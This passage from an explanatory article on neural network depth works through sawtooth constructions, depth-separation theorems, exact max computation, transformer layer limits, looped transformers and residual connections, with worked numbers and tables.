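In a network with one input and one hidden layer, a node can bend the graph at only one point. So m nodes give at most m bends and m + 1 pieces, and 1,024 pieces need at least 1,023 nodes. With several hidden layers, a layer of m nodes can add up to m bends inside each straight piece it receives, so it multiplies the number of pieces by at most m + 1. That gives a minimum for every depth, which we can compare with networks that actually produce the sawtooth:

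| Hidden layers | Minimum nodes from the count | Nodes that suffice | Weights in that network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 3,073 |
| 2 | 62 | 64 | 1,153 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 93 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 61 |

The networks in the third column divide the doubling equally among their layers. With two hidden layers, for example, each layer produces a sawtooth of 32 pieces, using one node for each of the 31 bends and one more to set the starting slope. Most of the reduction in nodes comes from adding the second hidden layer. Going from five layers to ten doesn't reduce the number of nodes, at least with these constructions.

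Suppose the shallow network only has to approximate the sawtooth, and has 100 nodes in one hidden layer, so at most 101 pieces. It can cross the height 0.5 at most 101 times, while the sawtooth crosses it 1,024 times. The sawtooth is alternately above and below 0.5 in the 1,023 short stretches between its crossings, which form 511 non-overlapping pairs of neighbours. The network never crosses 0.5 in at least 410 of these pairs. In each of those, it is on the opposite side of 0.5 from the sawtooth in one of the two stretches, and its average error in that stretch is at least 0.25. Its average error over the whole range from 0 to 1 is therefore at least 0.1, whatever its weights. For comparison, a network that always outputs 0.5 has an average error of 0.25. A wider network can do better, but mainly by reproducing more of the teeth.

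### A gentle target also gets cheaper

The sawtooth may have no practical use because it is so sensitive to its input. Telgarsky pointed out in 2015 that its slope is exactly 2^k. With ten tents, changing the input by less than 0.001 can move the output from 0 to 1, so ordinary measurement noise would make the output meaningless.

But a deep network can use sawteeth as ingredients for something much smoother. Subtract a shrinking series of them from x:

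x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − T(T(T(x)))/64 − …

At x = 0.25, the first two subtractions give 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625, which is exactly 0.25². After ten subtractions, the result is the same dot-joining approximation to x² as before, now with 1,024 pieces and a largest error of about 0.00000024. The network needs ten hidden layers of three nodes each, two for the tent and one for the running total. A network with one hidden layer needs more than 700 nodes to get that close, because any straight line over a piece of length h differs from x² by at least h²/8 somewhere on that piece.

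On this ordinary curve, the deeper network adds only precision, but it does so with 30 nodes. Each additional decimal digit of precision multiplies the number of nodes in the shallow network by about three, but adds fewer than two layers to the deep one. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, credits several groups with similar results for smooth functions.

### Theorems about depth

Researchers count layers differently, so anyone comparing published results has to check which convention each paper uses. Safran counts hidden layers plus one, so the tent, which has one hidden layer, would have depth 2. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) describes its result as a gap between two and three layers, while a survey, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), describes the same result as a gap between "1-layer" and "2-layer" networks. So "depth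 3", "three layers" and "two layers" can all mean two hidden layers.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, turned the sawtooth argument into a general theorem. For every whole number k, there is a network with about k³ layers and a fixed number of nodes per layer that a network with about k layers can approximate only if it has at least on the order of 2^k nodes. Krishnan and Mossel, whose work Safran summarises, found a similar trade-off for exact computation on n binary inputs. A network of fixed width can do the computation with n + 1 layers, but with r layers of w nodes, w^r has to grow at least as fast as 2^n. Both results compare a shallow network with one whose depth grows with the problem.

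Eldan and Shamir showed that a single extra layer can matter as much. Their target depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin, and swings up and down as that distance grows. In a network with two hidden layers, the first can approximate the squares of the d inputs, which sum to the squared distance, and the second can use that sum to approximate the up-and-down curve. Each node in a single hidden layer responds only to the input's position along one direction, and Eldan and Shamir proved that a network with only one such layer needs a number of nodes that grows exponentially with d. The steepness of their target grows only polynomially with d, far more slowly than the sawtooth's.

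For about ten years, nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network already had two hidden layers. Safran's August 2026 paper proves one for every pair of neighbouring depths. The proof starts from a ridge shaped like the tent. An added hidden layer then folds 2^d small cubes onto one another, much as the tent folds the two halves of its input range together, so the network repeats the same function in every cube. The added layer needs at most a constant times d⁴ nodes.

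A network without the extra layer has a large error unless its layers are very wide. Each node in its first hidden layer switches on or off across one flat boundary, and Safran positions the cubes so that no flat boundary can cut more than d of them. With d = 20 there are 1,048,576 cubes, and 1,000 nodes can cut at most 20,000 of them, under 2%. In all the other cubes no node switches, so the first layer is linear there and can be merged into the next one. The remaining network is again one layer too shallow, so the argument repeats. If the shallower network has h hidden layers of at most 2^d/(2·d·h) nodes each, its average squared error is at least 1/24, which is half the error of always answering 0.5 (1/12).

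The theorem assumes that all the data lie at a distance from the origin that grows exponentially with d. Shrinking the data to an ordinary size makes the target exponentially steep, like the sawtooth. Data such as images are not exponentially far from the origin, and nobody has shown that the functions people want to compute from them are exponentially steep. So the theorem gives no reason to expect that the thirtieth layer of a working network saves exponentially many nodes.

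Depth may also matter for less extreme functions, but this is hard to prove. As Safran explains, Vardi and Shamir showed that if the shallower network has at least three hidden layers, proving an exponential gap under mild conditions would also solve problems about threshold circuits, which are networks of on-off nodes, that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. The lack of a proof is therefore only weak evidence that no ordinary function has such a gap.

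Safran cites a result by Hsu, Sanford and colleagues that one hidden layer can approximate any target whose steepness stays below a fixed limit, when the data is spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube. For any fixed accuracy, the number of nodes needed grows only polynomially with d. The guarantee doesn't cover an accuracy that tightens as d grows. The even spread of the data also matters, since Safran and others found an exponential gap between one and two hidden layers for a gently varying target on a ball, under a different distribution and with a limit on the size of the shallow network's weights.

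The gap also depends on measuring a network's size by its number of nodes. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) instead uses a norm, which reflects the overall size of the weights and multiplies from layer to layer. For the sawtooth with 2^k pieces, that norm is at least (2^k − 1)·2^k at every depth, or about a million for ten tents. No weight in our ten-layer network is larger than 4, but each layer stretches its input, and these stretches multiply. By this measure, depth has little or no benefit for the sawtooth. The number of nodes is more relevant to the memory and computation a network needs, while the norm is more relevant to how sensitive its output is to small changes.

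### Computing the maximum exactly

All these results allow some error. A separate question is whether adding depth lets a network compute functions exactly, at every input, that a shallower network could not compute at any width. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) points out that exactness is essential to this question, because one hidden layer can already approximate these functions as closely as desired on a bounded region.

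ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise-linear functions, whose graphs consist of finitely many flat pieces joined without gaps. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every such function of d inputs is a sum, with plus and minus signs, of maxima of d + 1 weighted sums of the inputs. So if some number of hidden layers is enough to compute the maximum of d + 1 numbers, it is enough to compute every continuous piecewise-linear function of d inputs.

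One hidden layer can compute the maximum of two numbers, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). It can't compute the maximum of three. Subtracting the third number from all of them leaves max(0, x, y), whose graph has three creases that start at the origin and run outwards. In a network with one hidden layer, each node creases the graph along an entire straight line, equally sharply all the way along. Creases can cancel only if they lie on the same line, and then they cancel along its whole length. So no number of nodes can make a crease that stops at the origin. Two hidden layers can do it:

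max(x1, x2, x3) = x3 + ReLU(x2 − x3 + ReLU(x1 − x2))

For 5, 3 and 4, the inner ReLU gives 2, the outer one gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the result is 5.

A network can find the largest number in a longer list by comparing the numbers in pairs, with each hidden layer keeping the larger of each pair. Two hidden layers are enough for four numbers, three for eight and four for sixteen. Hertrich and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that no network could do this with fewer hidden layers.

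The conjecture was wrong. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) showed that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of five numbers. Computer searches extended this to twelve numbers. In August 2026, *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026) still called it "completely open" whether any fixed number of layers would be enough for lists of every length. In October, *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) showed that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of any number of inputs, and therefore every continuous piecewise-linear function.

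The network built by Brunck and colleagues adds and subtracts many terms, each simple enough for two hidden layers to compute. A typical term is the larger of a weighted sum and a total of several two-way maxima. Although no single term is the maximum of the whole list, they chose the terms and signs so that everything cancels except that maximum and a remainder involving only shorter lists. They then apply the same method to the remainder.

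The paper is a new preprint, but there are good reasons to trust the result. It contains two different proofs. An AI system translated one into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the researchers confirmed that the Lean statement was the intended one. In *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, Zimmermann (2026) simplified the construction and also checked it in Lean.

So if width is unlimited, a third hidden layer never makes a ReLU network able to compute a function that was impossible with two. That is a real point in favour of the refinement view. The known price is very high, though. Zimmermann gives a formula for the size of the two-layer network, which we can compare with the tournament, using three nodes for each pair and two nodes to pass a leftover number on to the next round:

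| Numbers in the list | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | All nodes in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 8, in two layers |
| 4 | 11 | 314 | 9, in two layers |
| 6 | 22 | 315,872 | 17, in three layers |
| 10 | 56 | about 1.25 trillion | 31, in four layers |

The formula is probably far from the best possible. For four numbers, the tournament has only two hidden layers and needs nine nodes. For six numbers, *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives a network with hidden layers of 17 and 41 nodes. According to Safran, the best proven minimum number of nodes for two hidden layers grows only with the square of the length of the list, so nobody knows whether computing the maximum at this depth really takes a large number of nodes.

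Safran proved that for another function, a network with two hidden layers needs exponentially many nodes. The function has d inputs between −1 and 1, moderate steepness, and about 2^(d−1) points where its graph looks locally like the corner of max(0, x, y). At each of these corners, some node in the first hidden layer has to switch on or off. Otherwise that layer would be linear nearby, and the one remaining hidden layer can't compute such a corner. Each first-layer node switches along a flat boundary, which can pass through at most d of the corners, so the first layer needs at least 2^(d−1)/d nodes, or about 18 million for 30 inputs. With three hidden layers, the number grows only as d⁴. The lower bound is for exact computation and doesn't rule out a smaller network that comes close.

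### Where precision really matters

The two-layer result also depends on how fine the weights can be. Brunck and colleagues' second proof divides by n!, the product of all whole numbers up to n, which is 3,628,800 for ten inputs. Haase, Hertrich and Loho had already shown that if every weight is a whole number, computing the maximum takes as many layers as the tournament. *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (Myrisiotis, 2026) describes Averkov, Hojny and Merkert's general rule. If a prime number q doesn't divide the denominator of any weight, a network with K hidden layers can compute the maximum of at most q^K numbers. The rule doesn't restrict the biases.

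This affects real computers, which store weights as binary fractions whose denominators (2, 4, 8 and so on) are not divisible by 3. A network with two hidden layers and ordinary stored weights therefore can't compute the maximum of ten numbers exactly, because 3² is only 9. It will be wrong for some list even if its arithmetic involves no rounding. The tournament works with weights of −1, 0 and 1. Its extra layers make up for coarser weights, which is almost the opposite of the claim that a larger network only adds precision.

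Grillo and Montúfar's paper also helps explain why such shallow equivalents are hard to come across. For most architectures, they found whole regions of weight settings whose functions no shallower network can compute with generic weights, however wide it is. Generic weights are ones without special coincidences, such as several terms that cancel exactly. The equivalents that Brunck and colleagues construct depend on exact cancellation, so a small random change to their weights would almost certainly break the exact match, though the output might stay close.

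### When "only more precision" is a fair description

Comparing the smaller network with a constant answer, as well as with the larger network, helps show whether "more precision" describes the change well. It does if the smaller network is already far better than a constant and the larger one reduces the remaining error, but not if the smaller network is hardly better than a constant.

| Target | Error of the best constant | Smaller network | Larger network |
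|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, largest error | 0.5 | 0.5 with no hidden layer | 0 with two hidden nodes |
| x² from 0 to 1, largest error | 0.5 | 0.0156 with four nodes | 0.0039 with eight nodes |
| Sawtooth with 1,024 pieces, average error | 0.25 | At least 0.1 with 100 nodes in one layer | 0 with 20 nodes in ten layers |

The fact that a larger network can compute more functions isn't enough to refute the refinement view. For example, a network with one hidden layer can't compute the maximum of three numbers exactly, but on a bounded region it can come within 0.001 or any other positive margin. For most purposes, a second hidden layer adds only precision, unless the one-layer network would have to be impractically wide.

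Anyone who calls a deeper network merely more precise because a shallower one could do the same with more nodes should say how many more. Approximating x² to two or three decimal places takes only a handful more. The 1,024-piece sawtooth takes about a thousand nodes instead of twenty, and each extra tent doubles the thousand but adds only two to the twenty. When the shallower network would have to be wider than anyone could build, calling the deeper one merely more precise is misleading. The comparison should also keep the smaller network's depth fixed, since adding layers to it would concede that depth matters.

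These counts are for networks with the best possible weights, which training may not find. They also apply to standalone feed-forward networks. In a transformer, the number of layers matters in other ways too.

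## What extra transformer layers make possible

Two wide enough hidden layers can compute every continuous piecewise-linear function of a fixed set of inputs. But a transformer's input is a sequence of any length, and information moves between its positions only through attention, once in each layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it writes a token. Widening the layers raises that limit much less.

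### Following a chain of look-ups

Suppose a prompt contains the facts "a points to b", "b points to c" and "c points to d", followed by the question "Where do three steps from a lead?" For simplicity, assume that each fact and the question occupy one position each. At first, the question's position holds only a. In layer 1, its query can contain a, so it can match the first fact and retrieve b. The same layer can't also use b to match the second fact, because b is only available after the layer's attention step. Extra heads don't help, since all the heads in a layer compute their queries from the same input. The feed-forward network that follows can process b but can't read other positions.

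The question's position could therefore get b from layer 1, c from layer 2 and d from layer 3. But there is a faster way, because the other positions pass through the same layers at the same time:

| | Position of "c points to d" | Position of the question |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | c leads to d | a |
| After layer 1 | b leads to d in two steps | b |
| After layer 2 | a leads to d in three steps | d |

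In layer 1, the position of "c points to d" attends to "b points to c" and stores the combined link, "b points to d". In layer 2, the question's position, which now holds b, matches that link and gets d. Stored chains can double in length with every layer. With the facts in this order, L layers can follow up to 2^L − 1 links, or three links for two layers and 1,023 for ten.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, analyses a similar task and finds that the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the number of look-ups. The proof that fewer layers are not enough assumes a widely believed but unproven conjecture. So a transformer doesn't always need one layer per look-up, although it does for some tasks.

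### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues introduced the term "induction head" for an attention head that finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Such a head lets a language model continue a pattern that has appeared only once, earlier in the same prompt.

For example, the string b a e b c a b e b d e a ends in a. The previous a is at position 6 and b follows it, so the prediction is b. Two layers can find it in the following way. In layer 1, a head at every position attends to the position just before it and copies that token into its own stream:

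| Position | Token | Copied from the position before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | e | a |
| 6 | a | c |
| 7 | b | a |
| 12 | a | e |

In layer 2, a head at position 12 compares its own token, a, with these copies. Positions 3 and 7 match. The head gives more weight to position 7 and copies the token there, b, into the prediction.

With only one layer, position 12 could attend to position 6, which holds the earlier a but not the b that came next. Position 7 holds that b, but before layer 1 has run, it contains no information about the a before it.

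One layer can still do the task if it is large enough. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved how large it must be. They consider a prompt made of k pairs of tokens followed by a question mark. The second token in each pair is a bit, 0 or 1. The first token is 0 in every pair but one, where it is also a question mark. The correct prediction is the bit paired with that question mark.

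At the last position, a head computes a weighted average over the prompt. In a one-layer model, the k bits together contribute one vector and one total weight per head, and neither depends on which pair contains the question mark. The question mark could be in any pair, so these numbers must be enough to recover any of the bits, which takes at least k bits of information. The product of the number of heads, the numbers per head and the bits per number must therefore grow in proportion to the prompt's length.

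In a prompt of about a million tokens, k is 500,000. A layer with 32 heads that each return 128 numbers of 16 bits passes on 65,536 bits, which is fewer than k. The comparison is rough because the theorem leaves a constant factor open, but the limit is at least relevant at prompt lengths that people use. With two layers, the number of heads and the width can stay fixed, and only the number of bits in each number has to grow, with the logarithm of the prompt length. The argument does not apply to two layers because layer 1 can change each bit's vector according to the token before it.

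The theorem requires the right answer on every possible prompt, and a one-layer model might do well on ordinary text without meeting that standard, so evidence from trained models matters too. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models without feed-forward networks mainly used the connection between their layers to build induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed models through training and measured how much lower their loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap grew abruptly early in training in models with at least two layers, when induction heads formed, but not in one-layer models.

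Induction heads also matter in larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by setting the output of all the induction heads to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences from earlier examples in the prompt. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

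For longer patterns, depth can replace width. Suppose the head has to match the last 100 tokens instead of one. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) showed that two attention layers can do this with 100 heads in the first layer, while seven layers need only one head each. With feed-forward networks and normalisation included, three layers of one head each are enough. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) then reduced this to two layers. As with the maximum function in the previous section, a construction that uses several layers doesn't prove that the task needs them.

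Failed training runs don't prove that a model can't do a task. Earlier experiments had suggested that models with one head per layer couldn't match more than one previous token. When Rajaraman and colleagues trained such models for longer, a two-layer model learned to match four tokens and a three-layer model learned to match eight.

### L layers against L + 1

The shortcut for chains of look-ups works because earlier positions already contain the information needed to combine facts. Suppose instead that each fact includes a choice, such as "from b, red leads to c and blue leads to d", and the prompt gives the colours to follow only at the end. Current language models are decoders, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The positions that hold the facts have no access to the colours, so they would have to compute an answer for every possible sequence of colours.

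Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a theorem about a task of this kind, which they call L-sequential function composition. Let n be the length of the prompt, H the number of heads in a layer, d the number of entries per head and p the number of bits per entry. A decoder with L layers can't do the task if

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

With L + 1 layers, a fixed number of heads is enough, and d and p need to grow only as powers of the logarithm of n. An encoder, in which every position can attend to every other, needs only about log L layers, because the positions with the facts can attend to the colours. Unlike earlier limits for transformers with several layers, this one does not depend on unproven conjectures.

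The bound is tiny at realistic lengths. For a prompt of a million tokens, it gives the following:

| Layers (L) | Power of n | The theorem rules out H·d·p up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 1/256 | 1.06 |

The 32-head layer in the earlier example has an H·d·p of 65,536. For the theorem to rule out a one-layer model of that size, the prompt would need about 10^77 tokens, and for a two-layer model about 10^1233. So we can't directly conclude anything about models of real size from the theorem. It does refute the general claim that a slightly wider model can always make up for a missing layer, however long the prompt. Real models might fail at much shorter lengths, but showing that would take a stronger theorem or an experiment.

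### What a fixed number of layers rules out

No fixed number of layers seems able to solve some problems at every input length. Computer scientists describe these problems with circuits, in which bits pass through gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A threshold gate outputs 1 if more than a certain number of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits with all these gates can solve at a fixed depth for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) explain in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve anything outside TC0 in a single pass.

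TC0 still contains a great deal, including the addition of two numbers of any length, which fixed-depth circuits can do even without threshold gates. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition as something that fixed-depth transformers can't do, but this result makes that claim doubtful.

A better example is keeping track of five cups while someone rearranges them. If each move amounts to an even number of swaps, there are 60 possible arrangements. A circuit can combine moves 1 and 2 into a single move while also combining moves 3 and 4, and so on. For 1,024 moves, this leaves 512 combined moves after the first round, 256 after the second and one after the tenth. The number of rounds is small but grows with the number of moves. Complexity theorists generally believe no TC0 circuit can solve the problem at every length, but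 nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can carry out this kind of combination with four layers per round plus five more, or 4·⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers for n moves, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 32-layer model can therefore have weights that handle any sequence of up to 64 moves, and an 80-layer model can have weights that handle up to 262,144. The paper's introduction gives about 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding. The same formula applies to every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check.

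They also showed that a transformer can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph if it gains about two layers each time the number of points doubles. By their formula, 32 layers suffice for 128 points. But for n points, the construction adds n³ filler tokens to the prompt, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. The paper's figure of 2.1 billion points for an 80-layer model would require about 10^28 filler tokens, so it has no practical meaning.

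### Width and digits

Making layers wider doesn't remove the limit imposed by fixed depth. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width grows as any power of the prompt's length. The proof assumes that a simple program can construct the model for each length, so that nobody can hide answers in the weights. The limit also holds when the model can use many filler tokens as working space.

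Giving the numbers inside a transformer more bits lets it compute more, but only up to a point. If each number has the same number of bits however long the prompt is, the model can do only what fixed-depth circuits without threshold gates can do. Such circuits can't tell whether most of a long string of bits are 1. Letting the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length brings the model up to TC0. Adding more bits than that gains nothing, whereas adding layers continues to extend what the model can compute.

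These theorems don't say how a 6-layer model compares with a 24-layer model at a particular length. For that, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on the cup problem, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 moves. They varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512, and the width from 128 to 1,024 at a depth of 6. For each size they took the best model and found the last position at which it was at least 95% accurate. Their fitted lines give these lengths:

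| Layers | Width | Moves tracked, from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | About 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | About 30 |
| 24 | 512 | About 313 |

In a standard transformer, doubling the width quadruples the weights in each layer, so the two larger models have about the same number of weights in their layers. The deeper one tracked about ten times as many moves. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the weights matters as well as their number, at least for a task chosen to require many steps. But the width line is based on only four sizes, and most language model tasks are less sequential than this one.

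### A limit at every depth

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that every additional layer lets a transformer solve some new problem. Their proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, but it applies only to transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention.

In these models, one layer can count. For example, attention spread evenly over all the tokens so far gives the share that are opening brackets. The next layer can count the positions where some comparison of first-layer counts holds. Two layers can therefore check whether a string of brackets balances. Layer 1 checks at each position whether there have been more closing brackets than opening ones so far. Layer 2 checks that this never happened, and the totals must also be equal. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a one-layer transformer can't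 do this unless its size grows in proportion to the length of the string.

Yang and colleagues separated all the depths using strings with alternating runs of two letters, such as aabbba, which has three runs. A transformer with k layers can recognise strings with exactly k runs, but one with k − 1 layers can't do so at every length, however wide it is. They prove this limit by going through the layers one at a time and finding ever smaller stretches of the string where all of a layer's comparisons keep the same result, so the layer contributes nothing there. The one remaining layer can't distinguish two strings with the same letters in a different order.

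They then trained transformers to predict which letters could come next in such strings. This task is slightly easier, and the theory predicts that k layers can handle k + 2 runs. They counted a string as correct only if every prediction in it was right.

| Runs | Layers needed in theory | 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers | 8 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
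| 6 | 4 | 10% | 37% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 5% | 19% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 8 | 2% | 2% | 12% | 96% | 98% |
| 12 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 30% | 62% |

The results follow the theory closely for shallow models and less closely for deep ones. In theory, ten layers should be enough for strings with 12 runs, but the trained model got only 62% of them right. Five layers should be too few for 8 runs, but the model still got 75% right. This is possible because the theorem requires a model to be correct on strings of every length, and a model that fails this requirement can still get many strings of a few hundred letters right.

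The trained models also had no positional encodings, the signals that tell a transformer where each token is, though language models usually have them. The theorem has a version for common kinds of encoding, but Yang and colleagues expected models with these encodings to fail only on extremely long inputs. Their experiment confirms how depth works in a simplified transformer, but it is much weaker evidence about what a particular language model can't do.

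### Writing out the steps

All these limits apply to one pass through the layers, from the prompt to the next token. In chain of thought, a model writes intermediate results before its answer. The model adds each token it writes to its input and runs all its layers again to produce the next one. If an 80-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, the longest possible sequence of dependent layer operations grows from 80 to about 80,000, without adding any weights.

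Chen and colleagues point out that even a small one-layer transformer can solve the task with coloured links if it writes out one step per token. More generally, Yuan and colleagues cite a proof by Li and others that a fixed-depth transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates if it writes T tokens. For the cup problem, the model could write down the arrangement after every move.

Written steps are less efficient than layers on problems that a model can split up. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a fixed-depth transformer can still solve only problems in TC0 if the number of tokens it writes grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length. If the number of layers grows at that rate instead, a transformer can solve the cup problem. A layer can combine hundreds of pairs of moves at once, while each pass through the model adds only one token. Combining 1,024 moves therefore takes ten rounds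 inside the layers, while writing down every arrangement takes about 1,024 tokens.

A test of the layer limit in a real model must therefore prevent the model from writing out its steps. The test could give the model chains of one, two, three or more links between random letters and require the final letter as the next token. If accuracy falls to chance as the chains grow, but recovers when the model may write out each link, the model has probably learned the rule but can't apply it enough times before producing the next token. The order of the facts should stay the same across trials, since it affects how well the doubling shortcut works. The wrong letters should also appear in the prompt as often as the right one, or a model could beat chance without following the chain. Even a clear result wouldn't show how a larger model spreads the steps over its layers.

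### Running the same layers again

A model can also gain steps by running the same layers several times before it produces any output. For example, running the tent network ten times in a row gives the 1,024-piece sawtooth with the same seven weights. Researchers call a transformer that reuses its layers this way a looped transformer.

Looping a transformer's layers is the most direct test of the claim that only the weights change, because it changes the number of steps while the weights stay fixed. Adding ordinary layers changes both. A looped transformer is equivalent to a deeper one whose repeated layers share the same weights, so a deeper transformer with separate weights can compute everything the looped one can, with about the same amount of computation. If looping works as well as adding layers on some task, the task mainly needed more steps, and if it helps less, the task also benefits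 from more weights.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) proved that a looped transformer can simulate chain of thought, with one loop for each written step. According to *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), looped models in the 2025 paper's experiments nearly matched deeper ones on artificial reasoning tasks, and looping helped more on reasoning benchmarks than on tests of memorised knowledge.

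*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) shows a similar split. The researchers trained a 12-layer model with about 200 million weights that could repeat each layer. They compared it with a model that ran each layer once and another that had 36 separate layers. Bits per byte measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | Commonsense questions, accuracy | Mathematics, bits per byte |
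|---|---|---|
| Same number of weights, no loops | 47.7% | 2.163 |
| 12 layers, each run up to 3 times | 50.1% | 1.687 |
| 12 layers, each run up to 7 times | 49.8% | 1.659 |
| 36 separate layers | 52.3% | 1.801 |

The looped models did better on mathematics than the model with 36 separate layers. On commonsense questions, which depend more on knowledge of the world, looping recovered only about half the gain from separate layers, and more loops didn't help. These are small models from one set of training runs, but the pattern agrees with the earlier results.

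*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) measured how many bits of factual information models could store. Models stored about 2 bits per weight whether they ran their layers once or four times. At that rate, a model with 100 million weights holds about 200 million bits and would need more weights to hold more. But on Mano, a test of manipulating stored knowledge, the looped models did better than unlooped ones with the same number of weights.

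Adding separate layers gives a transformer more computation steps and more room to store facts. Looping, which reuses the same layers, adds only the steps. The extra steps are harder to reconcile with the refinement view than the extra storage is, because they can improve a model's answers to multi-step problems without any added weights.

On ordinary text overall, depth and the number of weights both matter, and repeating layers helps less than adding new ones. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compared looped and unlooped language models that ran the same total number of layers. A model with 410 million weights that looped four times performed about as well as an unlooped model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an unlooped model with a billion. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) also found that each additional loop helped less than the one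 before, and attributes this to loops adding depth without adding learned weights.

When there is little training data, adding new layers can work less well than repeating existing ones. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a looped model with 97 million weights scored 76.2 on a grammar test. Standard models trained on the same text scored lower as they got deeper, from 73.8 with 24 layers to 70.8 with 48, even though their training loss fell. The 48-layer model used as much computation per answer as the looped one, so its extra weights seem to have lowered its score.

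Extra loops can also fail completely. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) describes a six-layer model with about 100 million weights and a perplexity of 26.3 without looping. With no special measures to keep training stable, three loops raised perplexity slightly, to 27.6. With six loops, training broke down and perplexity ended above 1,300. The six-loop model could take 36 layers' worth of steps, but training had not found weights that made use of them.

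## Whether training makes use of the added nodes and layers

A network's function class contains everything it could compute with suitable weights, but training may not reach the best of those weights. For example, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained 20-layer and 56-layer image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. The deeper network made more mistakes on new photographs, and also on the ones it had trained on.

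The mistakes on training photographs rule out overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely and does badly on new ones. A lack of capacity can't explain them either. If 20 of the 56 layers had the smaller network's weights and the other 36 passed their input through unchanged, as in a function-preserving expansion, the two networks would make the same mistakes. So the larger network could have done at least as well as the smaller one, but training did not find the weights for it. Kaiming He and colleagues called this the degradation problem.

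The same thing happened on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The "plain" column gives the error on new photographs for ordinary networks, and the last column gives it for networks with the repair described below.

| Layers | Plain | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

An older explanation for such failures was that the training signal fades as it passes backwards through many layers. Kaiming He and colleagues thought this unlikely here, because their networks used batch normalisation and the signals they measured had not faded. Training for three times as long didn't help. They guessed that deep plain networks improve extremely slowly during training, but did not establish why.

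### Residual connections

The repair was to add each block's input to its output. If F is what a block of two or three layers computes, the block returns

y = F(x) + x

A shortcut, or residual connection, adds a block's input to its output, as in a transformer's residual stream. The shortcut has no weights of its own, but it makes it much easier for a block to pass its input through unchanged. One of the larger layers in the CIFAR-10 networks has 64 filters, each covering a 3 × 3 patch of 64 input channels, for a total of 36,864 weights. Without a shortcut, the layer needs 64 of those weights at exactly 1 and the other 36,800 at 0 to pass its input through unchanged. With a shortcut, a block does this when all its weights are 0, and training usually pulls weights slightly towards 0 anyway.

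He and colleagues acknowledged that a useful layer rarely leaves its input unchanged, but they argued that small changes to an existing signal are easier to learn than a whole new signal. The two 34-layer networks in the table have the same number of weights and nearly the same structure, so the 3.5 percentage point difference between them mostly reflects what training could find. At 18 layers, where training still works without shortcuts, adding them made almost no difference to the final error.

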